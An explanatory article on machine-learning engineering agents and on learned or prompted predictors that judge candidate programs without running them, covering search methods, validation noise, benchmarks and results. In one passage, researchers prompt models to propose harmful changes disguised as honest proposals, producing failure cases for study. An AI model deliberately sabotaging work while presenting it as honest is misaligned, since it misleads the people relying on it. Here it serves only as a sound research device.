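# Predicting instead of running candidate programs in machine-learning agents: efficiency gains and reliability risks

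## How agents search by running programs, and what a run tells them

Machine-learning agents are programs that use a large language model to do the work of a machine-learning engineer. A user supplies a dataset and a description of what to predict. The agent writes a complete program that trains a model on the data, runs it, reads the output and writes a revised program. It repeats this for hours, then submits the best program it has found. Each complete program is a *candidate*. *Execution*, or a real run, means training and scoring a candidate on the data. Runs take up most of the time on heavy tasks, so newer agents use a learned predictor to judge most candidates and run only a few. Judging whether this is worthwhile requires knowing how agents use the result of a run and how reliable that result is.

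### One task, one loop

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, once asked contestants to forecast demand for rental bikes. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses this competition as one of its test tasks. The training file holds hourly records from two years, each giving the time, season, weather, temperature, humidity, wind speed and number of bikes rented. It covers only the first 19 days of each month, and contestants must predict the hourly counts from the 20th onward. Kaggle scores the predictions by a logarithmic error, which depends on the ratio between the predicted and true counts, and a lower score is better.

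An agent's first candidate might extract the hour and weekday from the timestamp and train a set of decision trees on them. The agent cannot see the true counts for the later days, so the program sets aside some training rows, trains on the rest and measures its error on the rows it set aside. This error is the *validation score*. The error on the later days is the *test score*, which measures how good the solution is.

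The run may also fail. The bike training file has separate columns for rentals by casual and by registered users, but the test file lacks them, so a program that uses them as inputs will crash when it reaches the test data. The agent then reads the error message, drops the two columns and runs the program again. Besides a score, a run can therefore show whether the code works, where it broke if it didn't, and how training went.

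### AIDE's tree search

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is the agent on which most later ones build. It keeps every candidate in a tree. Each node is one program with its score, and each branch is an attempt to improve the program above it. A fixed rule, and not the language model, decides what happens next. One step goes like this:

1. The rule picks an action. If the tree has fewer first drafts than a preset number, AIDE drafts a new program. If it has enough drafts but holds a broken program that has not used up its repair attempts, AIDE debugs that program. Otherwise it improves the best working program so far.
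2. The language model writes the code. A draft starts from a short plan. A repair keeps the approach and fixes the fault shown in the error log. An improvement makes exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that any difference in the score has one cause.
3. AIDE runs the program.
4. A second call to a language model reads the plan, the code and the printed output, and writes a short report. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a study of AIDE's behaviour, gives the criterion: a program is functional if it runs through and produces a score, and buggy if not.
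5. The program and its score go into the tree, and a summary of earlier attempts goes into the next prompt. The full history would soon overflow it.

When the budget runs out, AIDE submits the node with the best validation score. On the bike task, its submission ranked 262nd out of 3,243 teams.

Each node requires one run. The agent uses the scores both to guide the search and to choose the final program, so an error in a score can do harm at both stages. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDE as a greedy search because it always returns to the current best program. In the paper's account, the score comes from five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the five results. This makes the score more stable but the run roughly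 five times as long.

### ML-Master's tree search

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, kept the three actions and replaced the greedy rule with one modelled on Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search starts at the root of the tree and walks down, at each fork taking the child with the highest value of

UCT = Q/N + C · √(ln N_parent / N)

where Q is the total reward that the child and its descendants have earned, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have paid off and the second favours branches with few visits. Suppose a parent has five visits behind it: four to child A, which has earned four points, and one to child B, which has earned none. A's average is 1 and B's is 0, but B's second term is twice as large as A's, and if C is above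 about 1.58 the search goes to B. AIDE would have stayed with whichever program had the best score.

ML-Master's reward is coarse. A defective candidate gets −1, while a working one gets one point each for beating the best score so far, repairing a fault in its parent, and completing a round of improvement. ML-Master then adds the reward to every node on the path back to the root. A bike program that lowers the best error from 0.45 to 0.44 gets the same point as one that lowers it to 0.35, so the reward for a successful run mostly reflects whether the candidate beat the best score.

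ML-Master stops searching a branch when more than three attempts at a node fail to improve on the best ancestor by 0.1%, or when the branch reaches more than 20 repairs in a row. Three workers search different branches at once, and each new prompt includes lessons from the parent and sibling programs.

Liu and colleagues report that ML-Master won medals on 29.3% of the tasks in MLE-bench, the standard benchmark in the field, in 12 hours per task. AIDE won medals on 14.7% with the same language model, though in a single run. The gain may not come from ML-Master's tree search, because ML-Master also changed the agent's memory and prompts, and the paper has no experiment that separates these changes. Toledo and colleagues varied the search method and the prompts separately. With AIDE's own prompts, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search gained nothing over the greedy rule. With better prompts,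 the greedy agent won medals in 45.5% of attempts and the Monte Carlo agent in about 47%, on an easier set of tasks. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six agents on 18 research tasks, also found that a simple greedy climber nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search did better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search did better where they were rare.

Both procedures require checking whether a new candidate beats an old one. For someone who wants to replace runs with predictions, this shared requirement matters more than the choice of procedure.

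### MLE-bench, and why a run can take hours

MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent works on each one offline, and the benchmark compares its test score with the original human leaderboard. The usual measure is the share of attempts that would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal. An agent has 24 hours per task, and a single program run may take up to nine hours. Many studies use only part of the benchmark, such as the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite or a mixed set of 30, so medal rates from different papers are often not comparable.

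The bike data take up less than 200 kilobytes, and a program can train on them quickly. The taxi-fare competition, which Jiang and colleagues also used, comes with 1.7 gigabytes of data. Tasks with images or long texts usually call for training a neural network, and cross-validation multiplies the work. Jiang and colleagues also found that AIDE's code grew longer and more complex fairly steadily as the search went on. If each run takes the full nine hours allowed, an agent running one program at a time can complete two runs a day. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that waits for each run to finish gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks.

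*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faulty program usually crashes within seconds, while a working one trains to the end. Agents therefore spend most of their running time on programs that work but that they will discard. Shorter time limits help somewhat. Toledo and colleagues cut the maximum run from nine hours to four, saw no difference in performance in preliminary tests, and got more working programs per search.

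An agent can also test more candidates by using more hardware. AIRA2, the agent of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, runs candidates on eight graphics processors at once, which allows about eight times as many runs in the same period. After 24 hours on the set of 30 tasks, its submissions ranked on average at the 71.8th percentile of the human leaderboard, compared with the 56.8th with one processor. With a newer language model, it reached the 81.5th percentile. But the extra runs helped only because later candidates built on earlier ones. When the eight workers each started from scratch and the agent kept the best result, performance stopped improving early, at the level a single processor eventually reached. Prediction is also meant to allow more candidates per hour, and these may likewise help little unless later candidates build on earlier ones.

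A stronger language model alone improved AIDE less. *MARS* (2026) lists medal rates for AIDE of 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### A run is an imperfect judge

These agents choose between programs by validation score, but the program with the better validation score doesn't always do better on the test set. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two scores agree in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. They kept 895 of the programs that AIDE and a related agent, AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs of programs for the same task. The program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of the pairs, so an agent that ran both programs and chose by validation score would have kept the wrong one in more than a quarter of the cases.

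The figure excludes pairs that Zheng and colleagues considered too close to call. In a real search, an agent constantly compares a program with a copy that differs by one change, and I expect validation scores to do worse on those comparisons.

 Every pair also counts equally, so tasks with many programs weigh more than tasks with few.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the validation and test data and to overfitting to the validation data, but they ran no experiment to separate the two causes. The bike task shows how the first can arise. If a program sets aside random rows for validation, each of those hours has neighbours from the same day in the training rows, with the same weather and much the same demand. The hidden hours come from days with no rows in the training data. If a candidate relies on neighbouring hours, its validation score will overstate how well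 it predicts the hidden ones.

Predictions made without a run can exceed 72.2% accuracy, although they also read that figure as a ceiling for such predictions. A predictor that learns from past test scores does not have to rely on the validation score. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained one that picked the better program in 79.4% of pairs from the same collection.

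### Overfitting or noise?

Toledo and colleagues measured how the gap between validation and test scores affects an agent by comparing ordinary searches with searches that used the test scores, which no real agent has. Using the test score throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo search, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 16.6 for AIDE. They then let the agents search by validation score and used the test score only to pick the final submission. This alone raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 points, which closed the whole difference in medal rate for the Monte Carlo and evolutionary agents and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones. The agents had therefore already found better programs than the ones they submitted.

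These numbers are upper bounds on what better selection could gain. Because a test set is finite, the highest test score in a large tree partly reflects luck. As a remedy, Toledo and colleagues tried taking the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best test result among them. This added about 10 points, but that gain is also partly luck, since three attempts have a better chance of a medal than one even when the selection is no better.

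They called the pattern "systematic overfitting". Over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate as judged by validation scores kept rising, while its true medal rate levelled off and even slipped a little. Such a curve can arise even when no program is overfitted to the validation data. If all candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random noise, the best score among ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best among a hundred about 2.5. The best score therefore rises as the search goes on, even though the programs are no better.

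Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, tested the two explanations against each other. They first let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, and saw the same early peak and decline in performance. They then used a separate process to compute the scores. AIRA2 splits the labelled data once for all candidates, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the held-out labels.

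The decline disappeared, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the change with gains of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 (their table of results implies slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7). Test performance kept rising even when the final submission was chosen by its score on the same 10% of the data that guided the search, and choosing by the untouched 10% made hardly any difference. If the agents had been overfitting the 10% used in the search, choosing by those scores should have done worse over time. They conclude that noise in the evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the earlier decline.

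This is stronger evidence than the curves of Toledo and colleagues, because it changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. But the new procedure removed lucky splits, faulty scoring code and inflated self-reports all at once, so the result doesn't show which source of noise did the most damage. In one case, a bug gave a program a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of that search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also acknowledge that true overfitting may return when agents have more computing power. Even with the fixed split, a gap of about four percentile points remained between the program AIRA2 submitted and the best one it had found.

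Each program behind the 72.2% figure set the data split used to compute its own score. Real runs would probably be a more reliable guide than that if the split were fixed, so a predictor that seems as good as a run when programs set their own splits might not be as good under a fixed one.

### The terms for judging without a run

A *predictor* is any model that evaluates a candidate program without running it. For example, a predictor might rank a bike program that uses the temperature and the hour of the day above one that uses only the temperature.

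A *world model* predicts or reasons about what a run would produce before judging the program. Ko and colleagues' model writes out the expected terminal output. For a bike program, this could be a training log that ends in an error of 0.42, or a message about a missing column, which the agent can use to repair the code. A *direct selector* skips this step and returns only its judgment, such as a 75% chance that the second program will score higher.

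*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a predictor picks the program with the better test score. A predictor that is right on 130 of 200 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 65%, and guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores how far apart the two scores are. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.60, and another scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise. A predictor maximizes its pairwise accuracy by picking the second program, which wins more often but has an average score of only about 0.31.

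*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated predictor makes 50 choices at 80% confidence, about 40 should be right. Lee and colleagues tested a general decision model, Kev-9B, that was 89% confident on average but right on only 54.5% of pairs, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a run was needed. Good calibration does not imply skill, because a predictor that answers "50%" to every pair is well calibrated but doesn't help an agent choose between the two candidates.

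### Two origins

Lee and colleagues name reinforcement learning and neural architecture search as the two sources of the idea of judging before running. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Since Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1991, researchers have trained models of the environment so that a program can try out actions in the model before taking them. MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games, planned its moves with such a learned model. Neural architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks. Training every proposed network takes too much computation, so researchers built performance predictors that estimate a network's final accuracy from its description, and methods that extrapolate the first part of a training curve to its end. Those predictors usually rate one design at a time, often from a set of options that people specified in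 advance. An agent such as AIDE writes free-form code, so a predictor for it has to assess whole programs that nobody has listed beforehand.

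## Asking a general language model which program is better

The easiest predictor to set up is a general language model, which needs no further training. It receives the task and two programs and predicts which will score higher. This takes seconds, and the agent can use the same model that wrote the programs. Accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. Of the information researchers have tried including in the prompt, results from earlier runs help the most.

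### The prompt

Zheng and colleagues turned this idea into a fixed test. Their prompt contains the competition description, a written report on the data and the code of two programs. The model writes a short argument, then gives the number of the program it predicts will win and a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions require it to connect properties of the data with choices in the code and forbid it from choosing a program merely for being deeper or more complex. If it argues from complexity, it must justify this for the data at hand and give a counterexample.

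Suppose one bike program trains decision trees on the hour, the weekday and the weather, and another trains a neural network that also uses the rental counts of the previous 24 hours. According to the report, the training data stop on the 19th of each month. The model could infer from this that the network will lack its most useful input for most of the test period, and pick the trees with a confidence of, say, 0.85.

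### The programs and pairs

Zheng and colleagues started with 1,329 working programs that AIDE and AutoMind had written using the language models DeepSeek-V3.1 and o3-mini. They removed duplicates, labelled the programs by algorithm and limited how many used the most common methods. This left 895 programs, at most 50 per task, from which they formed the 18,438 pairs. They put the better program first in half of the pairs, so a model that always picks the first program scores 50%. About a third of the pairs come from image tasks, a third from text tasks and the rest from tasks involving tables, time series and audio.

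The filter for near-ties removed only 348 of the 18,786 within-task pairs formed by the 895 programs, or about 2%, and 196 of the 348 came from a single task on the popularity of pet photos. Many close calls probably remain. The pairs are also concentrated in a few tasks, with 11 tasks supplying 73% of them and two others supplying three pairs each.

### The data report

A dataset of several gigabytes does not fit into a prompt, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a report, which they produced in three steps:

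1. GPT-5.1 writes a Python script that profiles the data. The script may load at most 10,000 rows or 1,000 images, prints only text and must not train a model. One line might count how often each target value occurs.
2. The script runs in a sandbox, and a person checks that its log contains no runtime errors. The log holds bare facts, for example that 91.5% of the targets are 0 and 8.5% are 1.
3. GPT-5.1 puts the log into words and adds what each fact means for modelling. In this example, it would warn that plain accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are so unequal. It may discuss the risks of different designs but must not recommend one, because a recommendation would bias the judge.

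One of the tasks is to judge how similar two phrases from patents are. According to the report for this task, the phrases average about two words, and only about 29% of the phrases to be compared in the test data also occur in the training data, so methods that handle unseen words well will have an advantage.

Zheng and colleagues call the report "verified", but the human check they describe covers the log and not the prose. For images and text, the report relies largely on metadata, so it may miss their content.

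### How often the models were right

DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons at length before answering, picked the better program in 61.5% of the pairs, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%. Both beat guessing but fell well short of the 72.2% accuracy of validation scores.

To test whether the models simply favour elaborate code, Zheng and colleagues had a language model rate every program's engineering, model architecture and data pipeline, each from 1 to 10. Always picking the program with the higher total was right in only 50.8% of the pairs. Complexity alone therefore barely predicts the winner, and the two models must have used something else.

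DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly less accurate when both programs came from the same search (60.4%) than when they came from different searches (61.7%). Accuracy should have been higher within the same search if the pairs were easy because an agent's early programs are crude and its later ones polished.

Accuracy was almost the same across three repetitions, so the answers are stable on these pairs. However, accuracy varied widely between tasks and dropped when the models had to rank more than two programs at once. The models' stated confidence rose with accuracy, which an agent needs if it is to act only on the more confident predictions. Each comparison used about 4,300 tokens, most of them input.

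Other models did worse. Jev, a decision model like Kev-9B, was right 56.0% of the time on the two-thirds of the pairs that Lee and colleagues set aside for testing. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model the same size as Kev-9B, was right about 53% of the time on most of the same pairs.

### What the data report adds

Zheng and colleagues also varied the input, using the full set of pairs. Accuracy was 56.7% with only the task description and the code, and adding a few rows of raw data barely raised it. It rose to 59.0% with the statistics from the log and to 61.3% with the written report. As a control, they paired the code with a report that did not belong to it. Accuracy was then 56.8%, about the same as with no report, so the gain comes from the report's contents and not from the longer prompt.

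One example shows how a report can settle a comparison. The task was to rate questions and answers on 30 subjective qualities. One program trained a deep neural network with attention between question and answer, and the other trained an ensemble of decision trees. The report listed about 5,500 training examples. From this, the model predicted that the network would overfit and correctly picked the trees, while people favoured the network. The researchers chose this case and present no larger comparison, so it can't show that models generally judge better than people.

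Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise from 59.0% to 61.3% to language models handling words better than numbers. A simpler explanation is that the prose also contains GPT-5.1's conclusions about modelling, so the judge receives a second model's analysis along with the facts. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The code alone gave more than half of the margin over guessing. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Kev-9B did equally well with and without the report, and the predictor they trained lost only 0.9 points when the report was removed, which shortened the input by 64%. A designer who uses a strong reasoning model should probably include a report, but should not expect it to make up for a weak model.

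### Reasoning and model size

To measure the effect of reasoning, Zheng and colleagues used a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, with at most 15 programs per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 55.9% of the pairs when it answered directly and 61.3% when it reasoned first. This 5.4-point gain is slightly larger than the 4.6 points the data report added on the full set. But the benefit seems to require a capable model. When Lee and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B reason for up to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose only from 52.8% to 53.1%.

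Zheng and colleagues also tested five models from the Qwen family, with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters. Accuracy levelled off above 30 billion. They conclude that further gains will come from better reasoning, not size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, because the five models include both general and coding versions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 differ from them in much more than their reasoning. Still, it shows that a larger model from the same family may be no better at this task.

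### Adding the history of the search

Zheng and colleagues' prompt contains no scores, but in a real search the agent has already run and scored some programs. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) include these programs and their validation scores in the prompt. They tested the method on 1,000 pairs of sibling programs (two revisions of the same parent) from earlier searches on 40 image, video and audio tasks.

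GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better program in 64.7% to 67.4% of the pairs. Accuracy was 68.0% with a majority vote of the three, and 69.4% when another language model call made the decision from all three arguments. In tests with GPT-5, accuracy rose with more earlier programs in the prompt and with a larger reasoning budget. Arguments were right more often when they cited earlier results or examined whether the code was correct.

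These figures are higher than 61.5%, but they do not show how much the models have improved, because Foster and colleagues set up the comparison differently. They removed pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.01 on a normalized scale. They also defined the winner as the program that reached the best test score, either itself or through its later revisions. This definition favours programs that are easy to build on. As they acknowledge, it also favours programs with good early scores, because the greedy search that produced the data revised those programs more often.

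Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), the same Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 46.6% of the time when it had to judge whether a revision would be better than its parent, equal to it or worse. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time.

### Predicting the size of a change

Choosing the better of two programs doesn't show how much better it is. Foster and colleagues avoided asking for scores because language models had forecast them unreliably in their early experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues did ask for scores in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), which covers some of the strongest current models.

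Bansal and colleagues chose eight tasks from MLE-bench Lite and, for each, a program that scored near the middle of the human leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to the program, implemented each one and trained the result. It then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs, for a total of 12 ideas per task. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for every task, giving 288 ideas. The researchers excluded 19 because the run failed or a predictor gave no usable answer, and analysed the other 269.

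Half of the ideas came from prompts for a change that would worsen the score but look like an honest proposal. Without these ideas, the data would have contained too few failures to test whether a model can predict them.

Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the resulting code changes. The tasks use different metrics, so Bansal and colleagues divided each score change by σ, the standard deviation of all measured score changes on that task. A change of +1σ is a typical-sized improvement for the task.

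In one task, the program has to predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that records whether the giver's name appears in the data. The name presumably appears only if someone gave a pizza, and adding the input raised the score by 2.75σ. Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of +2.96σ and Kimi K3 a change of −0.54σ. For a dog-breed classifier, Opus 5.5 predicted that a tenfold increase in regularization would change the score by −1.29σ, but the measured change was +1.00σ.

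| Model | R² | Expected share of the best idea's gain | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% |

R² measures how closely the predicted changes follow the measured ones along a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for an exact one. Its square root is the correlation between the two. If both follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest will on average bring a fraction of the best idea's gain equal to this correlation, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. For Opus 5.5 the fraction is √0.49 = 0.70. The last column gives the share of ideas for which the model correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. All five models underestimated large changes, but this does not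 affect how they order the ideas.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not clearly benefit, which fits the result for Qwen3.5-9B.

Context had a weaker effect. R² fell for the three strongest models when the prompt left out the code changes. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and only Opus 5.5's total gain, from the idea alone to the full prompt, clearly exceeds it.

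Bansal and colleagues also tested whether models are too optimistic about their own ideas. For each idea, they compared the prediction of the model that proposed it with those of the other four models, after correcting for each model's general optimism. Models' predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01σ higher (95% interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ). Favouritism is therefore no reason to avoid using one model both to write candidates and to judge them.

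In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other. The outcome therefore depends more on the idea than on which model writes the code. But the main study ran each idea only once, on small tasks with a 15-minute limit per run. Part of every measured change is noise, and nobody knows what R² a perfect predictor would reach.

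### Why these figures are not comparable with pairwise accuracy

The 82% for Opus 5.5 and the 61.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 come from different tasks, so the gap does not necessarily show a large advance. Opus 5.5 judged a single change to the current program, whose score it had. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no scores and compared two programs that might have nothing in common.

Simple rules also beat 50% in the study by Bansal and colleagues. About 43% of the ideas raised the score, so a predictor that always answers "worse" would be right roughly 57% of the time. Ideas meant to help did so in 88% of cases when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Of the ideas meant to do harm, 15%, 15% and 27% helped, respectively. A predictor that answers "better" for every idea meant to help and "worse" for every other idea would be right about 74% of the time, more than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3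 achieved.

A model can also predict the direction of each change correctly and still choose the worse candidate. Suppose two changes to the bike program would improve its score by 0.1σ and 2σ, but the model predicts improvements of 0.5σ and 0.3σ. It would pick the first change, which improves the score less.

R² has a different problem, because it depends on how widely the outcomes vary. If the measured changes had varied half as much and the predictions had been just as noisy, an R² of 0.49 would have dropped to about 0.19 with no loss of skill. The request for harmful ideas probably widened the range of outcomes. An agent normally proposes only changes it expects to help, so its predictor would probably have a lower R² in a real search. Measuring how far pairwise accuracy has risen would require testing the newer models on the pairs used by Zheng and colleagues.

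### Records of past experiments

Bansal and colleagues chose to test models on tasks without earlier results. They cite a study of tasks that did have earlier results, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Six of the settings involve training small language models from scratch, and the other three involve improving a model's mathematics, coding or running speed.

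Each experiment changes something in a fixed reference setup, such as the optimizer, and records the gain or loss. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the reference setup and a proposed change, and asked for the expected gain. In some conditions they also pasted records of earlier experiments into the prompt, without training the model on them.

Accuracy here is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured order of the changes, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. For the coding model, just 34 records raised it from 0.48 to 0.62, so a large archive was not always necessary.

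Records from other settings helped less. Across five settings that train small language models, 244 records from the other four settings raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729. The improvement was statistically clear in three of the five.

In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared adding records with using more reasoning or better models. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning level increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records at the lowest level increased it from 0.609 to 0.892. They also tested 13 language models with and without records. The weakest model with records reached 0.638, slightly more than the strongest model without them, which reached 0.621.

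Part of this gain needs no language model. A simple method that looks up the most similar past experiments and takes their median result reached 0.78 in the same setting. Many of the tested changes must therefore have closely resembled recorded ones, and a search that tries something new would benefit less. With records from other settings only, the simple method averaged 0.36, well below Opus 5 with no records. Unlike a language model, a lookup cannot judge whether an old result still applies. In one case, it predicted a gain from a variant of the optimizer Muon because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But the reference setup in the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

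Better ranking also led to better choices. Wang and colleagues had each method pick three changes out of 16 and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. In the setting with the 13 models, random picks fell short by 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Opus 5 fell short by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with them. The difference between Opus 5's two results is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0054 across repeated training runs of the unchanged reference model. In this setting, Opus 5 therefore achieved most of its gain over random choice without records.

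Long records make the prompt expensive. Judging 16 candidates cost about $6.30, or 39 cents each, while a typical experiment took 42 processor-hours and cost about $127. At the same $3 per processor-hour, 39 cents buys about eight minutes of processor time. A program that finishes sooner, as many on the bike data would, costs less to run than to judge this way, and running it gives a measured score.

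## Training a predictor on past runs

An agent that pastes old results into its prompt has to process them again at every judgment. Training stores what can be learned from them in the predictor's weights, so each later judgment needs only the new code and a description of the task. Two papers from October 2026 train small open models this way but differ on what the model should learn. Ko and colleagues trained a world model, MLE-World, to write out what a run would print. Lee and colleagues trained a direct selector, ForeCritic, to give only the likely winner of a pair. They also offer proofs that predicting the run does not improve the choice and can make it worse.

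### MLE-World: writing out the expected run

MLE-World is a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, that was trained further on logged runs. Its input has four parts: the candidate's code, the installed packages with their versions, an overview of the data, and the time limit. The overview lists the files, the size of each table, and the columns with example values. The input doesn't include earlier candidates or scores. Any of the four parts can determine how a run ends. For example, the same bike program may work under one version of a library and crash under the next, and a network that needs five hours will fail under a four-hour limit.

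From this the model writes a record with four fields, always in the same order:

1. The exception type, which is the name of the error that Python would raise, or a marker for no error. There are 82 possible values, and each one is a single token in the model's vocabulary.
2. The terminal output, including training logs and error traces.
3. The validation score that the program would report.
4. Whether the program would leave a submission file behind.

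For a bike program that uses the casual rentals column, the record might contain a KeyError and a trace showing which column is missing, but no score or file. AIDE can treat this record like the output of a real run and immediately start repairing the program.

The first token also provides a confidence value. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Ko and colleagues take the probabilities of the 82 exception types, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the confidence in the whole record. If "no error" gets 0.70, KeyError 0.25 and all the other types together 0.05, the confidence is 0.70. This requires no separate prediction. Strictly, the value measures only confidence in how the run will end, so a simple program that is sure to finish gets a high value even if its score is hard to predict. In tests, though, predicted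 scores and logs also matched the real ones more often when this confidence was higher.

The training data came from 757,186 runs logged while AIDE worked on MLE-bench tasks with five language models of 4 to 122 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues merged programs that differed only in comments or spacing, kept 17 tasks, and dropped runs with unclear scores or with hardware or network failures. After they set aside 1,700 programs for testing, 497,056 remained. Of these, 52.3% crashed, 7.0% ran out of time and 40.7% finished cleanly. They deliberately kept the crashes and timeouts because accurate predictions matter most in a search when the code is faulty.

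Training lowers the negative log-probability of each token in the real record, so a token in a progress message counts as much as a token in the score. The typical record has 186 tokens, only a few of which give the score. The dispute with Lee and colleagues is about this equal weighting.

### How often the predicted record is right

The 1,700 test programs include 100 from each task, and a search found no near-copies of them in the training data. Another language model judged whether each predicted output matched the real one. A predicted crash matched a real one if both would lead a programmer to the same repair, and a predicted clean run matched a real one if their main scores were within 15% of each other. The judge agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 cases. A predicted validation score counted as right if it was within 5% of the real one.

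| Predictor | Terminal output | Exception type | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copy the record of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Copy the record of the parent program | 22.3% | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Give the usual result for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

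DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a much larger model and wrote a median of 12,042 tokens per program, mostly reasoning, compared with 160 for MLE-World. But it had no results from these tasks to learn from, so the copying methods are a fairer comparison. Predicting the task's median score, without looking at the code, is right 55.2% of the time, about three times as often as DeepSeek. Much of MLE-World's lead over the prompted models on scores must therefore come from learning the usual range for each task. For terminal output, copying the record of a similar program rarely works, because one changed line can cause a new error. MLE-World's lead of 50 points over the best copying method on terminal output is therefore good evidence that it has learned how code leads to particular outcomes. On three tasks left out of training, its accuracy on terminal output fell to 53.3%.

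A tolerance of 5% is too coarse for choosing between good programs. If three bike programs have errors of 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, a predictor that outputs 0.43 for each counts as correct on all three but cannot rank them.

### ForeCritic: one pass, one probability

ForeCritic writes no text at all. Its input is one long sequence that contains the task description, the data report from Zheng and colleagues, both complete programs, the question of which will perform better, two short answer options, and a final decision token. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, processes the sequence once. Like any such network, it computes a list of numbers for every token, which reflects that token and the text before it. A small added component, the pointer head, takes the lists for the decision token and for the end of each option and converts them into lists of 256 numbers: q for the decision token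 and k₀ and k₁ for the options. It then computes

ℓᵢ = kᵢ · q / √256

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / (exp(ℓ₀/T) + exp(ℓ₁/T))

where wᵢ is the probability that program i wins. The temperature T makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the winner. With ℓ₀ = 1.2, ℓ₁ = 0.1 and the fitted T of 1.086, the first program gets a probability of 73%. Both programs come before the decision token, so the network can compare them directly and does not have to rate each one alone.

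The loss for a pair is −log w, where w is the probability that ForeCritic gave to the program with the better test score. The loss is 0.22 if it gave the winner 0.8 and 1.61 if it gave the winner 0.2. Over many pairs, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the true chances of winning, so the same training improves both accuracy and calibration.

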